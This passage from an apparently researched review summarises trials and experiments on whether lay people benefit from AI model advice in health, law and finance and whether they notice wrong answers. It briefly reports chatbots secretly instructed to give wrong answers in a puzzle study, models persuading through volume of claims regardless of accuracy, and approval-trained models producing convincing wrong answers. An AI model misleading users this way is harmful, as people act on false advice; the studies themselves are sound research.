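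| Primary care | Four general models, August 2026 | Physicians who could see the source | 67–79% right first diagnosis; physicians 57% | Partial: simulated patient |
| Clinicians' questions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 149 physicians, blinded | Specialised tool preferred | Distant |
| Legal research | ChatGPT, 2025 | Vals AI, with lawyers for comparison | 80% accuracy; lawyers 71% | Distant |
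| Money and consumer law | ChatGPT, late 2025 | Experts at Which? | 64% overall score | Close: everyday questions |
| Physics | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Two physicists | Nearly 8 out of 10 on average | Fairly close: short questions, chosen by physicists |

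## Randomised trials of the public using a model

Randomised trials can show what lay users decide after consulting a model themselves. Researchers randomly assign people to use a model or something else, so a difference in their decisions probably comes from the model and not from the kind of person who chooses to use one. In the most thorough trial with the public, which was about health, people who used a model did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

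### 1,298 adults and ten medical cases

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. The five levels ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, as real cases do.

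Participants had to choose a level of care and name every condition they based that choice on. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group could use any source, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The conditions in a response counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

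When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of responses. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the model users, so if about a third of the model users succeeded, roughly 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that doctors call red flags.

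The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Model users chose the right level in fewer than 44.2% of responses, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. Part of the problem was the models' own advice, which was right only 56.3% of the time even when they had the full case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also found that triage was the weak point of a later product.

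### Two places where the right answer disappeared

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could see how far a relevant condition got.

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

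The first drop, of about 26 points on average, happened before participants had anything to check. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The woman with the sore jaw made this mistake when she didn't mention her eye. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to cover anything else.

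The models also caused some of the failures. Two of them focused on a single term in the message that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice: one was told to seek emergency care, the other to lie down in a dark room. The second had described the case well enough but got a bad answer.

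The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more. The model had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most about half of those participants put one in their final answer. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so if participants had copied out every condition the model mentioned, they would have succeeded about 69% of the time, twice as often as they did.

Participants tried to choose among the conditions the models suggested, but did little better than chance. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, less than five percentage points better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

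Only the second loss, in which a user sees the right condition and passes over it, is a failure to check the answer. In the first, a user leaves out a symptom and gets a reasonable answer to a different question, so studying the reply won't reveal the mistake. Many of the errors at the second stage were false rejections, the opposite of overreliance, though participants also kept many wrong suggestions. The two losses need different remedies, because the model might repair a poor description by asking questions, but choosing among suggestions takes a clearer reply or a more knowledgeable reader. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that in a small trial, medical students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a model and 32.4% without.

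A few participants checked the model's answers sensibly. One deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But two people seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier German trial in which users did not have to describe the symptoms themselves. The 600 lay participants each read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw either ChatGPT's answer to the full description or the result from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's answer and rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's result.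 Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so its users closed about two thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and the app's.

The ChatGPT result isn't clear evidence of poor checking, because an unchanged average could mean that people ignored ChatGPT's good advice or that they followed its good and bad advice alike. The Ada result is more informative because it shows that lay people will change a wrong decision when a tool gives them reason to. In interviews for the same study, some participants said that too much information was overwhelming.

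### Why exams and simulated patients predicted so little

Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper ways of predicting how users would fare. One used 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's score on these questions was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

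Participants went wrong both in giving the model the relevant facts and in acting on its reply. An exam question tests neither step, because it supplies the facts and nobody has to act on the answer.

The researchers also simulated the conversations by having GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario and consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. Their choices were also far too uniform to represent real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

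The simulated scores were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that real participants' scores rose point for point with the simulated ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of care, and close to zero or negative for naming conditions. This is probably because a model told to act as if it knows no medicine still summarises its symptoms clearly and reads the whole reply. Nkansah and colleagues also used a model as the patient in their test, where general models diagnosed better than Polish physicians, so that lead may not carry over to real patients who consult the models alone.

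### Old models, invented symptoms and £2.25

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The most serious objection to applying their result today is that companies have since replaced all the models they tested with much better ones. Bean and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on performance. Newer models probably lose less at the first stage, since OpenAI reports that its free model now asks for missing information more often. The change at the second stage is harder to guess, because a more knowledgeable model doesn't make its reader any better at choosing.

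The patients were also imaginary. Someone reading about a headache can't feel how bad it is, or notice halfway through the conversation that light hurts her eyes. But the scenario lists the relevant symptoms in plain English, and a real patient might not have noticed them. The first difference makes the task harder than it would be for a real patient, the second makes it easier, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

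Participants earned £2.25 and had nothing lasting at stake. Somebody in real pain might write more and read more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. Low stakes could explain why every group did badly, but they don't easily explain why model users did worse than the control group at naming conditions, since both were paid the same for the same imaginary illnesses. The scenarios did favour the control group by describing common conditions, which the NHS website covers well. A model might have helped more with rare ones.

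A trial that lasts a few minutes also can't show what people learn with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They split the total effect of giving someone a tool into two parts:

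total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the change in outcome when a person first gets the tool, and the habituation effect is the further change once she has used it for every earlier decision. Bean and colleagues measured something close to the immediate effect, although some of their participants had used chatbots before. Habituation could improve or worsen outcomes, because a regular user may learn to describe her symptoms fully but may also stop reading the answers carefully.

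### Newer models, and models that ask first

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have measured how well lay people make decisions about health, law or money when using the models now on sale. Trials with 2025 models cover parts of this question.

In the most encouraging trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems and plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could consult several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though web search was probably less useful for these problems than the NHS website is for gallstones. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the beginners with models beat the experts, who had no models and much less time. Yet the models alone often did better still, so the gap between the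 model alone and the user with a model persisted despite better models and patient users.

The result was less favourable for practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which access to models from mid-2025 didn't improve beginners' completion of the main set of laboratory tasks, though few people in either group completed the set. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

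Medical researchers have concentrated on users' incomplete descriptions. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that learning to diagnose from an incomplete account is central to clinical training. The obvious remedy is to have the model interview the user.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who had real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and two chose their own questions. A result counted as correct if the system's first five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported receiving from a health professional.

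The four versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the questions came from medical training (77.5%) or from the model (72.1%). This is good evidence that changing only a model's instructions can enable it to recover much of what users leave out.

The accuracy figures come from the minority who reported a diagnosis (1,228 people). Some already had the diagnosis when they started the conversation and may have known which symptoms to mention. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not how users interpreted it. In the British trial, some people failed despite receiving a good suggestion, and a better list would not obviously have helped them choose from it.

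Users don't seem to mind a model asking them for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with two versions of a Gemini model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants found the version that asked for context more helpful and better suited to their situation. The study didn't measure whether that version's answers were more accurate.

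Another approach is to teach the user. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces to use a health chatbot with or without short lessons on how to talk to it, including some videos of no more than 30 seconds. People who had the lessons had longer conversations (about 1,500 words, compared with 1,220) and scored higher for awareness of their health needs (2.95, compared with 2.34). Raters judged awareness from the conversations, so the score may partly reward saying more. Because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether using it was better than not using it.

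### Money and law

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, show what can happen when a model asks users about their investment preferences and misunderstands the answers. They had 60 people play investors whose wishes were described in a short story. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed the participants about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers measured the correlation between this ranking and an expert's, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

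Participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert's when the adviser knew nothing about their preferences, and 0.31 when a personalised adviser used the interview. With the personalised adviser, the correlation was 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, which was worse than with the uninformed adviser. Participants nonetheless gave both advisers the same average competence score, 5.69 out of 7. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to use an outgoing adviser than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the outgoing one.

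Part of the contrast between good and bad interviews may come from the participants. Someone who confuses growth shares with value shares will give the adviser misleading answers and will probably also rank the shares badly. The groups were also small, and the model was weak even for 2025. The equal scores for competence are harder to attribute to these limitations.

A Korean experiment measured how far people follow a model's investment advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation and could revise their choice. OpenAI's models had produced both recommendations from the same information in spring 2024. On a scale where the cautious portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the two groups' final choices were 0.37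 apart on average. The gap would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice and 0 if everyone had ignored it.

About four in five participants revised their portfolios, typically moving them about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The choice of recommendation also had no detectable effect on the portfolios' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Going halfway is reasonable for someone who can't tell whether the advice is good, but here it meant that the risk people took with their pensions depended partly on which model they happened to get.

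The only trial with a recent model concerns a choice that has no right answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. In an earlier study, people who had 20-minute conversations with a model later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships (*Tailored to you*, 2026). The results may differ because people don't accurately report what they do, or because they may be more willing to take advice about their health than about giving to charity.

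There seems to be no comparable trial in law. The nearest evidence comes from a service run by the Czech legal organisation Frank Bold, which let 1,252 people put 3,847 questions to GPT-4. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) reports that about 70% of the questions contained no facts of the case. Some of them needed none, since about 65% asked for general information rather than advice. But a tenant who asks whether she can leave early without saying what her lease provides has left out a fact the answer depends on, like a patient who leaves out a symptom.

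### Real patients with a doctor watching

Clinics have tested conversational systems on real patients while leaving the decisions to someone else. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in Chinese hospitals of PreA, which interviews patients before they see a specialist. According to a review, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, and patients found communication easier. The specialists also received PreA's report on the patient, whereas the control group's reports gave only age and sex.

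*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5, in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients in the days before an urgent appointment, gave them a summary to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Eight weeks later, three physicians established the final diagnosis from each patient's records. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Other physicians, who didn't know the source, rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cheaper.

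These results are much better than the British trial's, probably partly because the model asks good questions. But there was no control group, and the patients' doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, which may have made the two agree more often. Clinic staff had also already ruled out emergencies, so the patients didn't have to decide whether they needed care, and a doctor would sort through the seven possibilities for them.

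A physician watched every conversation by video, ready to stop it if the patient seemed in danger, and corrected any errors afterwards. No conversation needed stopping. On three occasions the physician added something: a question to rule out a possible emergency, a correction to the date of an operation, and an explanation of when to seek emergency care.

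## Experiments on whether lay readers notice wrong answers

People who chat with a model get different answers depending on what they type, which makes it hard to tell how well they check those answers. Some researchers have therefore fixed the answers in advance, so that they know which ones are bad, and measured how often readers reject the bad ones. In the two experiments that come closest to measuring a detection rate, lay readers rejected only 13% and 20% of the bad answers.

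### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had GPT-3 also answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. GPT-3 is several generations older than the models now on sale. Four physicians then judged whether everything in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as highly accurate if no physician said no and at most two said maybe. The other 44% of answers formed the low-accuracy group.

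The researchers picked 30 answers from each group and 30 of the doctors' own replies. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. The preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the full results.

| Participants' ratings | Doctors' replies | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
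|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had read all of GPT-3's answers and kept only those they judged valid, the share of low-accuracy answers would have fallen from 44% to about 42%.

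Shekar and colleagues' data don't show how many participants would have followed harmful advice. They describe a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice, but they measured only how willing people were to follow the advice, on a five-point scale, and the physicians graded the answers for accuracy, not harm. Willingness also didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

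"Low accuracy" is also a weaker label than "wrong". An answer could receive that label with one yes and three maybes, and the physicians used "maybe" for information that was debatable or depended on the patient's situation. These physicians knew that a machine had written the answers. When six other physicians graded GPT-3's answers and the doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that lay readers failed to reject may therefore have been acceptable.

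The doctors' replies were also weak, because they were quick posts on a website, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix his subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Surgeons do use lung reduction for emphysema, a different condition with nearly the same name, so a layperson who had looked up the operation could easily have found GPT-3's answer more convincing.

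Readers may have had some sense of the answers' quality. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label made people trust GPT-3's accurate answers more, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

### Puzzles with a planted mistake

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles, which left no doubt about which answers were wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

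Their first experiment had 359 participants, who each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If every refusal to follow counts as a rejection, then

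detection rate = 100% − 79.8% = 20.2%

false rejection rate = 100% − 92.7% = 7.3%.

If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people checked its answers this well, about 8.7% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% if they accepted everything.

The detection rate is only a rough measure of checking. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" before the chatbot gave the same answer counts as having followed a wrong answer, though she would have been wrong anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, even though these figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence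 didn't fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran two more experiments, giving some participants a time limit in one and payment and feedback in the other. The table shows the rates implied by all three experiments. The last column assumes that half of the chatbot's answers are wrong, as roughly half were in the experiments.

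| Condition | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 46% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 48% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | 52% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 48% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 38% |

Under time pressure, participants rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so their checking was useless. Without a time limit, their checking was only a little better, except when they had payment and feedback. Participants in that condition earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They caught twice as many wrong answers as participants without payment and feedback, and rejected fewer right ones.

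Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. If the payment was the main reason, people with a lot at stake may check chatbots' answers fairly well. The result is less encouraging if it was mainly the feedback, since users often get no feedback on professional advice.

There are several reasons not to apply these rates to professional questions. One is that a puzzle contains everything a reader needs to check the answer. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. A tenant can't use arithmetic to check whether her landlord gave valid notice. This difference should make errors in professional advice harder to detect.

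Other differences could make errors harder to catch in the puzzles. The planted errors were the ones people find most tempting, whereas a wrong answer about tax may not match anything the reader already believes. Most participants also had nothing to gain from redoing the sum, while a tenant facing eviction has a good reason to look for mistakes. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than a current model would be on such questions. People used to good answers from ChatGPT could reasonably have trusted it.

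The puzzles are still informative because nobody needed specialist knowledge to solve them. In the medical experiment, readers may have accepted poor answers because they didn't know enough to object. The puzzle readers had all the information they needed and still accepted about four in five wrong answers. Some may have found the puzzles too hard, but the improvement with payment and feedback suggests many could have checked more carefully.

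### Legal advice from an unnamed source

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's legal advice with that of lawyers. The researchers prepared 18 short questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on Reddit. ChatGPT answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered those in their own field. Lay participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on an answer.

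In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. Another 50 who knew the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, which is not a significant difference. The researchers then repeated the test with 78 new participants who didn't know the source, and they also preferred ChatGPT's advice, by 7.08 to 6.82.

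Another 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer and did somewhat better than chance. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from another source, a typical participant would have a 59% probability of ranking the lawyer's answer as more likely to have come from a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results don't measure error detection, because Schneiders and colleagues didn't evaluate the accuracy of the advice. Participants were right to prefer ChatGPT's answers if they were better and mistaken if they were worse, but the ratings would look the same in both cases. The gap was also small, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice.

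Recognising the source is a different skill from finding errors. A reader who identifies every answer written by ChatGPT and rejects them all will reject its right answers along with its wrong ones, so her detection rate and false rejection rate will both be 100%. Knowing the source would help her choose between ChatGPT and a lawyer if she knew which was usually more accurate, but it wouldn't help her decide which of ChatGPT's answers to doubt.

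In one of the questions, the client says that his father has a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and said that the section bans unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order covering a particular road. ChatGPT repeated the client's mistake, as with the wrong ISA allowance in the test by Which?, so its answer matches the question more closely than the lawyer's does. A lay reader could easily take that match as a sign that ChatGPT's answer is right.

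### Which cues track accuracy

People judge information by rules of thumb when evaluating the source would take too much effort. Researchers established this for websites, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) discusses how chatbots add to the problem. A chatbot may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence, so a reader who stays in the conversation has no independent source to compare it with.

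Goldman's formula for weighing testimony also works for such cues. The reader multiplies her odds that the answer is right by

P(cue | answer right) / P(cue | answer wrong).

In the GPT-3 experiment, readers judged 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid. If low-accuracy answers are counted as wrong, and an answer has a 90% chance of being right, learning that such a reader judged it valid raises that chance only to about 91%. Learning that the reader judged it not valid changes the chance more, lowering it to about 78%, but readers seldom judged answers not valid.

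Participants in that experiment found the low-accuracy answers about as easy to understand as the accurate ones. Fluent explanations can even make errors harder to notice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice.

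If the two lay figures are on the same scale, explanations help on average when 13a > 21(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, or when a is above about 62%. A good model could easily exceed that. Explanations might then improve lay users' decisions overall while making those users worse at noticing the remaining errors.

In the legal experiments, participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers', even though ChatGPT's scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

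The conversational format can also make information seem more credible. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl and colleagues (2024) compared conversations with static, encyclopaedia-style text. They attributed part of the effect to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Participants only watched or listened to someone else's supposed conversation, and Anderl and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger in a real one.

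*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports a test that used both true and false health texts. Readers found the true texts more credible than the false ones in every format, so their judgments tracked accuracy to some extent. But they found false texts more credible in the form of a conversation with a model than in an article with the same words. The discussion forum format had a similar effect and received the highest ratings overall, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

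Length seems to be an unreliable cue. The accurate and low-accuracy GPT-3 answers didn't differ significantly in length, so readers couldn't have used it to tell them apart. People also don't always prefer longer text. They preferred ChatGPT's legal advice, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers' advice, which averaged 170.

Confident wording is a useful cue only if the model is well calibrated. It couldn't help readers spot errors in the puzzle experiments, because the chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric triage test were also highly confident about the emergencies they missed. Trials with stated uncertainty test whether better signals would help users.

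Agreement with what a reader already believes can be a good sign that an answer is right, provided that her beliefs are usually right. A retired builder has reason to be suspicious if a chatbot contradicts what he knows about damp. But this test can fail, as the puzzles show. Suppose a participant works out her own answer first and accepts the chatbot's only if the two match. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so she would accept 45.8% of the chatbot's right answers. If all her mistakes were the tempting ones, she would also accept 54.2% of its wrong answers, so agreement would be a reason to trust the chatbot slightly less.

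Real participants probably made other mistakes too, which would make their agreement with the model more useful than this suggests. But popular misconceptions cause the same problem in medicine and law, because the reader and the model may both have learned them. Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing, because people who miss an error may reward an answer that sounds good.

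### Persuasion without accuracy

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rate it again. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, talking to a model raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as talking to a canvasser did.

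The models' advantage seems to come largely from how much they can write. The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against an AI. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This suggests that a claim can persuade people whether or not it is true.

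The result most relevant to error detection is that participants' sense of being misled was almost unrelated to their partner's accuracy. The correlation between their ratings of whether the partner had "lied or made things up" and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A reader's sense of whether a chatbot was misleading her would therefore have given her almost no help in judging its accuracy. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

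Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to mark individual claims as true or false, so their experiments don't measure how often people notice false claims. A participant might notice that a figure was wrong without thinking that her conversation partner had made it up. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to check them. By contrast, a user who reads a single answer about her lease can take as long as she likes to check it.

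A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a mistake. Policy questions have no agreed correct answer, and some participants may have been persuaded by accurate facts they hadn't known. The models had instructions to persuade, while a chatbot answering a medical question normally has instructions to help. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary users accept wrong advice, or that models are better than human experts at making people believe a particular false statement.

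## How qualifications change the ability to find errors

The lay readers rejected 13% of the doubtful medical answers and 20% of the wrong puzzle answers. People trained in the relevant field generally catch more errors. In the studies that allow a comparable estimate, the better-qualified groups caught a little under half of the errors they were shown.

### Doctors and laypeople rating the same answers

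*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors and laypeople directly. Three models answered the same 30 questions, which patients had posted on a Reddit forum. Five doctors and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
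| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors' accuracy ratings separated the best and worst models by 0.54 points, while the laypeople's trust ratings separated them by only 0.15. The laypeople still thought ChatGPT gave the clearest steps to take, and on that scale they ranked the models in the same order as the doctors did for accuracy. But they found ChatGPT's answers the hardest to understand.

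For individual answers, the correlation between lay trust and the doctors' accuracy ratings was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. These figures are imprecise because there were 30 answers per model. The true value for ChatGPT could plausibly be between about −0.33 and 0.39.

Disagreement within each group also limits how high the correlation could be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average ratings was 0.49 for the doctors and 0.50 for the laypeople. Even if lay trust followed accuracy perfectly, the expected correlation would be only about

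√(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5.

By that rough standard, the laypeople did about as well as they could have on Gemini's answers and poorly on the other two models'.

The comparison doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody asked the laypeople whether an answer was accurate. There were also few glaring errors to find, and the doctors reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. Most of the doctors were still in specialist training.

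### The same wrong advice at three levels of experience

A better test gives the same wrong answers to people with different amounts of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

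When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

A radiologist who chose the correct category despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so these percentages are minimum detection rates. A radiologist who chose the wrong category despite a right suggestion must also have rejected it, which gives false rejection rates of about 20%, 19% and 18%. The inexperienced radiologists overruled right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so they gained little or nothing from checking. The most experienced ones caught more than twice as many errors without rejecting more right suggestions.

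The suggestions were categories with no explanation, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have responded to a fluent chatbot. It also didn't test laypeople, since even the least experienced participants were radiologists. Other evidence on seniority is weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the benefit that 42 orthopaedic physicians got from a model did not differ significantly by seniority, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

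### Medical students and the missing symptoms

Students partway through their training can apparently gain a lot from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomised 68 students in Marburg, Germany, who had at least begun their internal medicine courses. Each worked on three written cases, with or without GPT-4o. Accuracy was 77.5% with the model and 32.4% without it.

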